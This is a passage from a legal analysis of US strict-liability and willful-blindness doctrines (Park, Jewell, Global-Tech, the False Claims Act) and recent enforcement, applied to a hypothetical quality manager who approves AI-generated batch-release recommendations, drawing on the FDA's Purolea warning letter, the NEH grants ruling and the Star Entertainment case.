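HHS set out to exclude the three Purdue executives for 20 years. It cut the term to 15 because they had helped the authorities fight OxyContin abuse, and an appeals board cut it to 12 because it found no evidence that the misbranding had harmed patients' health. The executives then sued, arguing that a crime requiring no dishonesty could not be one "relating to fraud".

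The executives lost that argument 2–1 in the D.C. Circuit's *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012). Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that exclusion depends on the facts behind the conviction, not the legal definition of the crime. Purdue had committed fraud, and the executives had admitted they had the authority to stop it. They also argued that ending a career over a crime that requires no guilty mind might violate due process. Ginsburg answered that exclusion is not a criminal penalty, and that the government may refuse to deal with senior officers "who could have but failed to prevent a fraud". But he ruled that HHS had not explained why it chose twelve years, four times the usual three, and the court sent the length back for HHS to reconsider. HHS had never before excluded anyone for more than ten years on such a basis, according to BioCentury's *Appeals Court Upholds HHS's Exclusion of Former Purdue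 Execs*.

In a paper for the Federalist Society, a critic of the doctrine objects that a 12-year exclusion amounted to a life ban at the executives' ages. The critic also says that HHS could have held a hearing on whether they were trustworthy but relied on their guilty pleas alone. The complaint is fair, because exclusion exists to protect federal programs from untrustworthy people, and nobody had found that these three were untrustworthy, only that they had been in charge. Baird adds that HHS gained the power to exclude people in 1977, two years after *Park*, so the Supreme Court never considered that power when it upheld the doctrine. By early 2012, insurers were selling executives cover for losses from *Park* convictions, including exclusion.

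The fraud clause would probably not apply to the quality manager if she were convicted over an honest mistake with one batch, because the conviction would not relate to fraud. But if a colleague had faked the test results, the manager could face exclusion without having known about it.

### The 2025 order against strict liability

On May 9, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, "Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations" (Federal Register, 2025). The order describes strict liability offenses as "generally disfavored" and tells agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. Under the order, prosecutors should focus on people who allegedly knew their conduct was unlawful. It also requires each agency to publish a list of its criminal regulatory offenses within a year and strongly discourages prosecution for unlisted offenses.

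The order does not change the Act or *Park*, and it gives defendants no rights they can enforce in court. It also may not last. Sidley's *Strict Liability in the Crosshairs* (2025) recounts that the order revives a policy from the end of Trump's first term, which President Biden revoked within months.

It is also unclear whether the order covers *Park* cases. The order defines a criminal regulatory offense as a federal regulation that carries a criminal penalty, whereas the misdemeanor in *Park* comes from a statute. A post on Marler Blog calls on the attorney general to state in writing that the order does not apply to that misdemeanor. The distinction may be less clear in practice. Reed Smith's *HHS Announces Policy on Criminal Referrals for Regulatory Violations* notes that conduct charged under the statute often breaches detailed regulations, such as the FDA's manufacturing rules. The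 firm thinks the FDA may send fewer cases to prosecutors as a result.

HHS, the FDA's parent department, published its policy on such referrals in June 2025. It copied four factors from the order:

- the harm or risk of harm;
- what the person stood to gain;
- whether the person had specialized knowledge or a professional license;
- evidence of whether the person knew of the rule and knew that the conduct was unlawful.

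An honest quality manager would do well on the second and fourth factors but badly on the third, since approvers often hold their jobs because of their expertise. The policy does not bind HHS.

The list of offenses followed in May 2026, when HHS (2026) identified 26, including 14 that belong to the FDA. Seven of those 14 are strict liability offenses, and the other seven require intent to defraud or mislead, or a second conviction. HHS promised to evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate". But because it listed the seven strict liability offenses, the order's warning against prosecuting unlisted offenses does not apply to them.

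The Justice Department made a bigger practical change when it dissolved its Consumer Protection Branch, which had coordinated food and drug prosecutions nationally. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026), more of this work may now fall to local federal prosecutors who have less experience with the Act. Marler Blog reports that 23 of the branch's prosecutors moved to a new health and safety unit.

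### Cases since the order

None of the prosecutions of individuals in Ropes & Gray's review of 2025 rests on the officer's position alone. The most prominent defendants were three former executives of Magellan Diagnostics, whose devices gave falsely low results in lead tests. Steven Johnson, a former FDA enforcement lawyer, presents these as *Park* cases, and in *United States v. Winslow* he cites the doctrine as the government's authority for bringing them. But prosecutors did not need *Park*, because the defendants' guilt rested on what they knew. The chief executive and the chief operating officer pleaded guilty to felonies that involved intent to defraud and mislead, and the head of quality admitted making false statements to the FDA. The judge sentenced the chief executive to a year of home detention.

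In another concealment case, from March 2026, prosecutors charged ExThera Medical and its former chief regulatory officer with hiding patient deaths linked to an experimental blood filter, according to Cooley's *DOJ Targets Failure to Report Adverse Events* (2026).

The strict liability misdemeanor is still in use, at least against companies. In May 2026 Abuelito Cheese pleaded guilty to it over a listeria outbreak that killed one person and put 13 in the hospital. The FDA had warned the company about its plant months before the outbreak, and Regulatory Oversight's *From Warning Letter to Guilty Plea* (2026) presents the case as a lesson for manufacturers that ignore such warnings. Marler Blog's account mentions no charge against the company's officers. The most recent food executives it lists as pleading guilty to the misdemeanor are Johannes Vulto, a cheesemaker, and Mary Ann Bliesner,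 the owner of a juice company. Their cases date from 2024, and both received probation. Vulto's plant had been testing positive for listeria for more than two years.

### Restraint or difficulty of proof?

Difficulty of proof is probably not why prosecutors bring so few cases against officers who were merely in charge, so they may be choosing not to bring them. The misdemeanor requires only a violation and an officer with the power to prevent it, and a company that pleads guilty has already admitted the violation. In 2012 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline agreed to plead guilty and pay $3 billion to settle allegations that included fraud and failure to report safety data. Prosecutors charged no executives, perhaps for good reasons, but the misdemeanor would not have required them to prove what any executive knew.

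The difficulty of proving knowledge helps explain why cases that begin with allegations of it so often end in misdemeanors. In *No Walk in the Park*, a defense lawyers' reply to Daval and colleagues, Wasserstein and Ellison (2022) point out that prosecutors who charge a felony under the Act can always fall back on the misdemeanor if the jury does not believe there was fraud. The Acclarent trial ended that way. In 2022 ten of twelve jurors favored acquitting Paul Kruse, the former president of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, of fraud felonies. The following year he pleaded guilty to a single misdemeanor and paid $100,000. Prosecutors in these cases thought that the officer knew, but accepted a conviction that did not require them to prove it. A misdemeanor plea is therefore weak evidence that the officer did not know.

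Prosecutors' restraint explains more of why these cases are rare, although much of it looks like practical calculation. Baird reports that Park cases dwindled in the 1980s because the Justice Department was short of resources and thought the penalties too small to be worth the effort. Some judges felt that civil penalties were more suitable. Ropes & Gray adds the risk that an appeals court will reverse the conviction on due process grounds. Daval and colleagues, quoted by Wasserstein and Ellison, suggest that some prosecutors dislike punishing people without proof of intent and expect jurors to dislike it too.

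Such restraint can weaken when priorities change. In 2010 the FDA's commissioner promised more misdemeanor prosecutions of responsible officers, and the KV, Osborn and Jensen cases followed over the next three years. Prosecutors sought prison for Osborn, though they had not accused him of knowing about any violation. Bentivoglio and colleagues write that the government also sought imprisonment for the DeCosters, but Food Safety News reported otherwise.

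The published cases also understate how much prosecutors use the doctrine. As Bentivoglio and colleagues note, nobody outside the government can count how often prosecutors threatened an officer with a Park charge and then dropped it, or accepted a plea to another crime. Still, the known cases roughly suggest that a quality manager who had checked a batch carefully and had no sign of trouble would be an unusual target, while one who kept approving the system's recommendations after repeated warnings about it would look much more like Park, the DeCosters or Vulto.

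## When does choosing not to know count as knowing?

Unlike the *Park* misdemeanor, most serious federal crimes require proof of what the defendant knew or intended. This gives people a reason not to find out. A courier who never asks what is in the package can truthfully tell a jury that he did not know. Courts have tried to close this gap with the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The doctrine came from nineteenth-century England. American federal courts now apply it to crimes as varied as drug smuggling, health care fraud and pollution, according to the law professor Kenneth Simons in *The Willful Blindness Doctrine*.

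Unlike strict liability, willful blindness requires the prosecutor to prove what was in the defendant's mind. A person who never suspected anything is innocent, however careless. A jury applying this rule would probably have acquitted John Park, because he asked a colleague about the Baltimore warehouse.

### Jewell: the driver who did not look

Charles Jewell and a friend were in a bar in Tijuana when a stranger who called himself Ray offered to sell them marijuana. They declined, and Ray offered them $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right". Jewell took the job. He later told a federal agent that he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk. He found nothing and assumed the border officers would find nothing either. He had noticed a "void" in the trunk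 but had not investigated it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment behind the rear seat.

Prosecutors charged Jewell with knowingly importing and possessing marijuana. The trial judge told jurors they could convict even if Jewell was not actually aware of the drug, as long as his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". They convicted him, and nine of thirteen Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict in *United States v. Jewell* (1976).

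Judge James Browning, writing for the majority, argued that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge. He also argued from ordinary language, since people say they "know" things they are less than certain of. Finally, he feared that smugglers would exploit a rule requiring positive knowledge. Many couriers could honestly testify that they didn't positively know what they were carrying, so a jury could convict them only by misjudging their honesty or ignoring the law.

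The first two arguments do not fit together well. If Jewell knew about the marijuana in the ordinary sense, the jury needed no special rule to convict him. If he did not, the court was punishing him for something other than what the statute prohibited, on the ground that it was just as bad.

Browning relied on the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. Judge Anthony Kennedy, dissenting with three colleagues, pointed out that Jewell's jury had heard neither part of that definition. Kennedy imagined a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package. The child may intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he thinks it very probably contains drugs. Kennedy also thought that without the exception for actual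 belief, jurors might convict Jewell merely for failing to search the car as a reasonable person would have. Finally, he objected that the instruction allowed the jury to convict a man it thought ignorant, even though the Code defines knowledge and does not offer a substitute for it.

The Code's test also has gaps. Simons notes that it does not require a person to have avoided finding out, so a driver who thinks the car very probably contains drugs counts as knowing it even if he had no chance to look. The test also does not specify how high a "high probability" is. Simons thinks the drafters meant more than 50%, because they used a weaker phrase, "substantial" risk, to define recklessness. If so, the exception for honest belief has almost no effect, because someone who puts the chance of drugs at 70% can hardly also believe that there are none.

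### Global-Tech: the copied fryer and the lawyer who was not told

The Supreme Court adopted a fuller test in a patent dispute over a deep fryer. SEB, a French company, held a US patent on a fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 the American firm Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech Appliances, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for a foreign market, so it carried no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether selling its fryer would infringe any patents, but did not tell him that the fryer was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer.

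SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other retailers to infringe its patent, and won a jury verdict. Pentalpha argued that it had not known of the patent until it heard about SEB's earlier suit against Sunbeam. A lower appeals court thought it enough that Pentalpha had deliberately disregarded a known risk that SEB had a patent.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), eight justices held that this standard was too loose but that Pentalpha still lost. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that inducing infringement requires knowledge of the infringement, and that willful blindness satisfies the requirement if two things are true:

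1. The defendant believed there was a high probability that the fact existed.
2. The defendant took "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact".

Alito said these requirements keep willful blindness distinct from recklessness and negligence. Pentalpha's chief executive, John Sham, would have been negligent at worst if he had never thought about patents, and reckless if he had seen some risk of a patent and sold the fryers anyway.

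Sham had done more than that. He held many US patents and knew that products made for overseas markets usually lack US patent markings. He chose such a product to copy, then didn't tell his lawyer that the design was a copy. The Court could not "fathom" any motive for withholding this except to prepare a claim of plausible deniability. Asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better with that information, Sham replied only that patent searches are not an "easy job".

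Kennedy, by now a justice, was the sole dissenter. He wrote that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He also doubted that willful blindness and knowledge are always equally blameworthy. A lawyer who avoids finding out whether a client is lying on the stand may be less guilty than one who knowingly helps the client lie, and Kennedy thought legislators should decide such questions. He added that even if the moral argument was right, it belonged to criminal punishment, whereas patent law exists to promote invention.

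He also thought the new rule was unnecessary, because jurors can infer actual knowledge from a person's efforts to avoid evidence of it. And he objected that the majority appeared to accept willful blindness as knowledge for every federal crime that requires it, in a civil case where criminal defense lawyers had filed no arguments. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) agreed that the ruling might reach that far, and noted that the Court had never before let willful blindness substitute for actual knowledge.

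Pentalpha's jury had not heard the two-part test either. The company had not challenged the jury instructions in the appeals court, so the justices refused to consider a new trial. They decided that the evidence was sufficient. Kennedy would have sent the case back to the appeals court to review a trial transcript of more than 1,000 pages.

### The looser standard of the False Claims Act

Congress can avoid Kennedy's first objection by writing a broader standard into the law, as it did in the False Claims Act. The Act imposes civil liability on anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. It defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

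The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc.* (2023) distinguishes deliberate ignorance from reckless disregard. Deliberate ignorance means being aware of a substantial risk that a statement is false and intentionally avoiding steps to check it. *Global-Tech* required a high probability instead of a substantial risk. Reckless disregard means being conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and submitting the claim anyway. A whistleblower who relies on reckless disregard does not have to prove the second part of the *Global-Tech* test, that the defendant avoided learning the truth.

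The case concerned two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway. Medicare and Medicaid often pay a pharmacy no more than its "usual and customary" price for a drug. Whistleblowers alleged that for years the chains had offered customers discounts while reporting their higher retail prices to the government. They also had evidence that the companies believed they should report the discounted prices and had tried to hide them from regulators. The lower courts still ruled for the companies. They reasoned that because "usual and customary" was ambiguous, a company could not have acted knowingly if a reasonable person might have read the phrase in a way that permitted its reporting.

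All nine Supreme Court justices held that a company that thought its claims were false cannot escape liability just because somebody else might have made the same claims honestly. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the test is what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim. The same reasoning protects people who made an honest mistake. Even this looser standard therefore requires fault, and under the Court's definitions a billing clerk who never suspected an error would probably not be liable.

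The whistleblowers proved knowledge but still lost at trial. In March 2025 a jury found that SuperValu had knowingly submitted false claims but that the government had lost no money as a result, so the company was not liable, according to Arnold & Porter's *No Cause for Concern* (2025). The judge denied a new trial that November, according to Bloomberg Law's *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case* (2025). An appeal was pending in March 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief.

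### Can juries tell blindness from carelessness?

Simons accepts willful blindness in principle. He calls it "recklessness plus" because the person not only runs a risk but also has a culpable reason for staying ignorant. But after studying hundreds of recent cases, he concluded that courts should stop using the doctrine until research shows that jurors can apply it accurately, or at least limit it to people who had a highly culpable reason for not finding out.

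It is unclear what makes avoidance "deliberate". *Global-Tech* seems to require active steps, such as withholding a fact from a lawyer or telling an employee not to look into something. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, has also accepted "purely psychological avoidance", a decision not to ask. In 2006 its judges admitted that it is hard to tell a person who suppresses their curiosity from one who has none, because nobody can see what the defendant was thinking. In 2019 they said that the rule is for people who bury their heads in the sand like ostriches, and does not require everyone to be as inquisitive as Curious George.

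The same court was more skeptical in 2015, in the case of a man paid to smuggle money into Mexico. The judges reasoned that he had no need to know where the money came from, so his failure to ask did not show that he was avoiding the truth about a drug operation. They allowed that a failure to ask might count as evasion where it was "a violation of duty". That exception would matter to anyone whose job is to ask, including many people who approve others' work.

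Jurors may also struggle with the categories. Simons, who took part in some of the research, describes experiments in which ordinary people sorted invented defendants using the Model Penal Code's terms for states of mind. They could reliably tell negligent defendants from blameless ones and reckless defendants from negligent ones, but not knowing defendants from reckless ones, even with better definitions. A later study found that people tend to think recklessness is enough for punishment even where the law requires knowledge.

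Willful blindness falls on the boundary that participants could not identify, although the experiments did not test willful blindness itself. The results are more worrying for reckless defendants than for careless ones, whom participants usually identified correctly. However, other work that Simons cites found that people surprisingly often attribute purpose, the worst state of mind, to defendants whom lawyers would consider merely reckless or negligent.

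Jury instructions often make the problem worse. Courts usually tell juries that negligence is not enough to prove knowledge, but many do not say the same of recklessness. In a 2018 case, an appeals court approved an instruction that let jurors find that the defendant knew if he was aware of a high probability and acted with "deliberate disregard" of it, which is close to the definition of recklessness. Appeals courts frequently find mistakes in these instructions but almost never reverse the conviction, often because they think other evidence sufficiently showed that the defendant knew.

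### How well does the defense answer this?

The Ninth Circuit reconsidered *Jewell* three decades later in *United States v. Heredia* (2007). Carmen Heredia was driving her aunt's car through Arizona when border agents found 349 pounds of marijuana in the trunk, covered with dryer sheets. Before setting out, she had noticed a smell of detergent and had not believed her aunt's explanation for it. At trial she admitted that she had suspected drugs, but said she did so only after passing the last exit before the checkpoint, when it was too dangerous to stop.

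Judge Alex Kozinski upheld Heredia's conviction and the doctrine. He reasoned that a person who fails to investigate because it is unsafe has not *deliberately* avoided the truth, so prosecutors need not also prove that the defendant wanted an excuse for court. He answered the concern about confusion by noting that the law presumes jurors follow their instructions. Heredia's jurors had to find both awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance, and the judge had told them to acquit if she was "simply careless". Kozinski wrote that recklessness "never comes into play" because nobody instructs the jury about it.

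This is a weak answer to Simons. The presumption that jurors follow instructions is a legal convention, and the experiments give some reason to doubt it here. Jurors who have never heard of recklessness also cannot know that it is not enough. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, tells jurors not to convict someone who was "negligent, careless, or foolish", but still does not mention recklessness.

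Judge Andrew Kleinfeld voted to uphold the conviction but thought the majority's test was far too broad. In his view, it would make a criminal of a man who carries his mother's suitcase without searching it, though he suspects it contains marijuana. It might even cover FedEx, which knows that some of its packages must contain drugs but doesn't open them, to save time and avoid offending customers. The FedEx example is less clear than Kleinfeld suggests, since the company has no reason to think that any one package probably contains drugs. But it might well think that a full truck does, and the test does not specify whether jurors should consider the package or the truck.

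The four dissenters, led by Judge Susan Graber, thought the doctrine unnecessary. Graber wrote that if a husband comes home at one in the morning every Friday with lipstick on his shirt, his wife's friends will say that she knows about the affair, even if she refuses to seek confirmation. Juries can draw the same kind of inference about a drug courier. Graber added that neighboring sections of the drug law punish people who had "reasonable cause to believe" something, so Congress knew how to require less than knowledge.

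Supporters of the doctrine have a better argument when ignorance is planned, especially in business. Simons describes an insider-trading case in which a trader told a recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the stock tips came from, so that he could deny knowing if the government asked. It would be strange if that conversation helped either of them avoid liability. Simons also concedes that if courts abandoned the doctrine, some might quietly stretch the meaning of "knowledge" instead, which would hide the problem without solving it.

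This argument therefore justifies convicting people like Sham and the traders, whose efforts to stay ignorant left evidence that they suspected the truth. It does not justify convicting someone of a crime of knowledge when the only evidence is that they failed to ask, because a jury could not tell a guilty person from an incurious one. Requiring an outward act of avoidance, as *Global-Tech* seems to, would remove much of the risk of convicting the incurious. It would also let off some people who had strong suspicions and kept quiet, but they are still reckless, and a legislature can make recklessness itself a crime with a lighter sentence.

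### Four states of mind

Suppose a food wholesaler supplies cinnamon to army kitchens in several states. Its head of quality certifies on each invoice that the cinnamon is free of lead, but one shipment contains lead. The table shows which standards would cover her, depending on her state of mind. The *Park* column assumes the strict reading of that case, under which an officer can be guilty even if she took reasonable care. The last column uses the *Global-Tech* test. Under the Model Penal Code's definition, she would count as knowing in both of the last two rows if she thought lead highly probable, because the definition does not require that she avoided finding out.

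| State of mind | *Park* misdemeanor | Negligence | False Claims Act | Willful blindness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Could not know:** the lead escaped every test a careful company would run | Yes, if she had the power to prevent the shipment | No | No | No |
| **Did not think to ask:** it never occurred to her to test for lead | Yes | Yes, if a reasonable person would have tested | Probably not | No |
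| **Suspected and did not ask:** the price was oddly low and she thought lead likely, but she ordered no test | Yes | Yes | Yes, as reckless disregard | Disputed: *Global-Tech* seems to require an active step, but the Seventh Circuit has accepted a decision not to ask |
| **Suspected and blocked the answer:** she thought lead highly probable and told the laboratory not to test for it | Yes | Yes | Yes, as deliberate ignorance | Yes |

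## What would these doctrines do to someone who approves an AI recommendation today?

In October 2025, FDA inspectors at Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a drug manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan, found a real case of someone who did not think to ask. The company had been selling drugs without validating its manufacturing process, meaning it had never shown that the process reliably makes what it is supposed to make. When the inspectors pointed out that the law requires validation, the company replied that it had not known because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

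The exchange appears in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter the FDA sent to the company's owner and president on April 2. According to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), this was the first time the FDA had cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI to meet the agency's manufacturing rules.

Purolea had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. The FDA told the company that if it used AI to draft such documents, it had to check that they were accurate and complied with the rules. Failing to do so breached a regulation on the quality unit, the part of a drug company that approves or rejects its products and procedures. The plant also had many problems unrelated to AI. Inspectors saw insects, filth and leaves, and the company had released its homeopathic drugs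 without testing them for microbes.

Purolea's AI documents were less opaque than a screen that shows only "release". Someone with the right training could have read them and noticed what was missing. The company lacked that training but could have hired a consultant who had it.

The letter matters more for what the FDA wants from now on. If Purolea resumes production, an authorized member of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendation from an AI agent". Health Law Advisor's *FDA Warns Against Over-Reliance on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* quotes Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug center, saying much the same about drug companies in general, except that Davis wants the reviewer to be an "expert". The FDA therefore expects a plant that uses AI in this way to have an approver much like the invented quality manager. Neither statement explains how that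 person should review a recommendation whose reasons nobody can inspect.

In its warning letter, the FDA threatened Purolea with seizure of its products and a court injunction, but did not mention criminal charges against anyone. Prosecutors can later use such a letter against its recipient, as they did against John Park. An owner who received this letter and then let AI-written documents through without reading them would be in a similar position.

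According to Just Security, it remains uncertain how prosecutors and courts will treat harm involving generative AI, so the likely result for the quality manager has to be inferred from older cases.

### Can someone with a veto be powerless?

Suppose the manager approves a batch on the system's recommendation and the batch turns out to be contaminated. Under *Park*, prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred, that she had the authority to prevent it, and that she failed to do so. The contaminated batch is a violation, and she could have held it instead of approving it.

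The quality manager's exposure may be much wider than that one batch. The FDA called Purolea's drugs adulterated partly because its methods and controls did not meet the manufacturing rules. A drug can be adulterated in this sense even if nothing is wrong with it. The rules cited in the letter require a company to do appropriate laboratory testing on each batch and to review the batch records before release. If she skips those steps because the software recommends release, all 250 batches a year are potential violations, not just the two or three that are contaminated. Being able to explain the software would not help her, since the rules would still require the tests and the review.

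A manager who follows every rule is at risk only over batches that are actually bad, and for those she would need the powerlessness defense. Her lawyer would argue that every test came back clean, that nobody could have seen inside the software, and that preventing the shipment was therefore "objectively impossible". The prosecutor would reply that she could have refused to sign.

*Park* does not settle how the doctrine applies to the quality manager. Anyone who walked through the Baltimore warehouse could see the droppings, but the quality manager, who has the power to stop a shipment, may not be able to tell when one needs to be stopped.

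If the power to refuse were enough by itself, nobody with a veto could ever use the defense. The manager's only sure way to obey the law would be to hold every batch, and patients would get no medicine. That is hard to reconcile with Frankfurter's reason for putting the risk on company officers, that they at least had an opportunity to find out what they were shipping. But a prosecutor could reasonably reply that Burger asked for the highest standard of foresight, and that the company created any impossibility itself by choosing to rely on software that is wrong 1% of the time.

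On the most defensible reading, opaque software does not make an approver powerless if there was another way to check the batch. That fits the case of Minoru Hata, who could have thought of the wire cage sooner. The issue at the manager's trial would then be whether any available test would have found the contamination. If even a slow or unusual test would have found it, the defense probably fails. If none would have, she has a serious argument, and a stored sample that passes every known test would support it.

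The case is harder when the right test exists but the manager has no budget for it. Liability then depends on who in the company could have paid for the test.

### Ignorance that the manager arranged

Other charges require proof of knowledge, and the easiest to prove may be false certification rather than a charge about contamination. If the manager's signature certifies to the FDA that she reviewed the batch records, and she did not, she knows the certificate is false. Prosecutors would not need the doctrine of willful blindness, and it would not matter whether anyone could explain the software.

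It is much harder to show that she knew a batch was contaminated. *Global-Tech* requires that she believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. If nobody can find out why the system recommended release, she has not avoided learning anything. She also correctly believes that any one batch has about a 1% chance of being contaminated, which is not a high probability.

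A prosecutor might define the fact more broadly, as at least one bad batch shipping during the year. If the manager approves every batch, that is highly probable, and she may well know it. The package and the truck in Judge Kleinfeld's FedEx example raise the same difficulty. The yearly probability seems the wrong one to use, because prosecutors would normally charge her over a particular shipment. It would also catch managers who are trying hard, since even one who stops half of the bad batches will probably let one through in a year.

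The result can change if the manager chose not to know, although it also matters when she made that choice. Suppose the system's log marks about three batches a year as doubtful, and two of those three turn out to be contaminated. The manager sees that today's batch is marked and cancels the laboratory test so that there will be no bad result on file. A jury could probably convict her of a crime that requires knowledge, because she thought contamination was more likely than not and took an active step to avoid confirming it.

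Suppose she switches the log off in January because she would rather not have the warnings on record. This seems more calculating than canceling one test. But when she signs for a contaminated batch in June, she still thinks there is only about a 1% chance that it is bad. She took a deliberate step but never believed that this batch was probably contaminated, so she does not meet the *Global-Tech* test. An executive who buys a system that gives no explanations, because explanations might be used in court, could escape in the same way. The doctrine has trouble reaching people who avoid suspicion in advance rather than look away once they suspect something.

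If the manager skipped an available test but had no particular reason to doubt the batch, that is usually negligence and at worst recklessness. If she strongly suspected a problem with the batch, the Seventh Circuit's exception for a failure to ask that is "a violation of duty" would count against her, because ordering tests is her job.

The False Claims Act comes closer to covering the January decision, because it requires awareness of a substantial risk rather than a high probability. For a drug that patients inject, a one-in-a-hundred chance of contamination might well be a substantial risk. If federal health programs pay for the drug and the manager certifies its quality to them, switching off the log could make her civilly liable even though it would not prove knowledge in a criminal case.

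### "The AI did it"

An approver might also argue that the software made the decision. The government tried this in the case over the canceled humanities grants, suggesting that ChatGPT had done any sorting by viewpoint and that Justin Fox had only used it to draw out the context of each project.

Judge Colleen McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, compared this excuse to that of Geraldine Jones, a character played by the comedian Flip Wilson, who used to say that the devil had made her do it. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and Fox had pasted ChatGPT's rationales word for word into the spreadsheets of grants to cancel. McMahon held that the government had made the classifications its own by adopting them. She added that lawyers whose briefs cite cases invented by AI could offer the same excuse, but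 that most accept their punishment.

The judge could see that many of ChatGPT's answers were bad without an explanation of how it reached them. It classified a series of talks on Chinese American veterans as DEI, but not a program for veterans and others in West Texas, on the ground that the second "focuses on veterans". It also classified a plan to restore a Dutch colonial house in Albany as DEI. Anyone who read a page or two of the spreadsheet could have noticed these problems. An approver who says that nobody can see inside the system is therefore likely to be asked what was visible on the screen.

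The ruling concerns the Constitution and the government as an institution. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026) reports that McMahon permanently blocked the terminations. Because the plaintiffs had sued Fox only in his official capacity, she did not have to decide whether he should pay or be punished. The opinion is strong authority that a decision belongs to the people who adopt the AI's output, but it does not establish how careless they must be before a court can hold them personally liable.

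The California Legislature adopted a similar rule for civil cases in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). Baker Botts explains that since January 1, 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An approver would presumably count as having used it. The statute, published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

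If a patient in California sued the quality manager over a contaminated batch, the manager could not argue that the software had released it on its own. That argument was already weak, since the software needed her signature. She could still argue that she had tested the batch properly, that nobody could have foreseen the fault, or that the vendor and her employer were more to blame. The new statute removes one defense without creating strict liability, so it is much milder than *Park*.

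### Rank, time and the authority to refuse

The quality manager has real authority over each batch, but some approvers have only formal authority. Congress had given the chair of the NEH power over grants, and Michael McDonald was acting chair when DOGE arrived. He testified that he disagreed with Fox that a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, was about DEI. Its grant was cancelled anyway. McMahon concluded that the DOGE staff had used McDonald's signature to carry out decisions they had already made.

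She was deciding who had exercised power unlawfully, and McDonald was not on trial. But this kind of evidence would help an approver who claimed to be powerless. If the plant director released every batch that the quality manager put on hold, the quality manager's signature would show very little about her power. A prosecutor might reply that she could have resigned or called the FDA. That seems weak, because *Park* concerns the authority that comes with a person's position in the company.

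An Australian case shows how rank can affect what the law requires of people given too much to read. Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), sued eleven directors and executives of the casino company Star Entertainment over the company's handling of money-laundering risks. ASIC accused them of breaching their statutory duty of care and diligence, which is roughly a negligence standard.

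Two executives admitted breaches before the trial. In March 2026 Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that two more had breached the duty but cleared all seven non-executive directors, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*. Mathias Bekier, the former chief executive, had failed to deal properly with a consultant's report on weaknesses in the company's controls. He had also failed to manage the risks from Suncity, which brought in high-spending gamblers, even after learning of media allegations about it. Paula Martin, the chief legal and risk officer, had been involved in misleading the casino's bank.

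The court later ordered Bekier to pay A$700,000 and banned him from managing companies for six years, and ordered Martin to pay A$400,000 and banned her for seven. Both filed appeals in July 2026, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified*.

Lee discussed AI, which was not at issue in the case, because the directors complained about how much they had to read. Board papers ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. Lee had little sympathy, since a board can control what management sends it. *The role of AI in corporate governance* (Sharry, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that he suggested AI might help directors cope if they used it openly and under a formal policy. AAP's *Warning to boards as ex-Star boss raked over the coals* reports that he also warned them against becoming reliant on computer-generated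 output. He made these remarks in passing, and no director lost the case for having used AI.

Lee's reason for rejecting the complaint does not apply to most approvers. A board that receives its papers ten minutes before a meeting can postpone the decision. A quality manager who gets ten minutes per batch may have no way to change that, and a claims reviewer almost certainly has none. Lack of time is therefore a better excuse for people lower in an organization.

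Lee's treatment of missing information is also much more lenient towards approvers than *Park*. ASIC had argued that a reasonable director would have asked more questions and acted on the answers. Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* explains that Lee rejected this because directors cannot breach their duty by failing to act on facts they did not have. He accepted that the non-executive directors had reasonably relied on management to report problems, whereas Bekier knew the risks were higher than the board papers suggested.

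On this approach, a regulator would have to show that what the quality manager already knew made it careless not to order the laboratory test. It could not blame her for ignoring a result she never had. The Australian duty might not cover her, since it applies to directors and officers. Ashurst notes that an officer is typically someone who helps make decisions affecting at least a substantial part of the business.

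Lee allowed directors to rely on managers unless they had reason to doubt the managers' honesty or competence. It is unclear how far anyone may rely on software in the same way, though repeated unexplained errors would presumably be a reason to stop.

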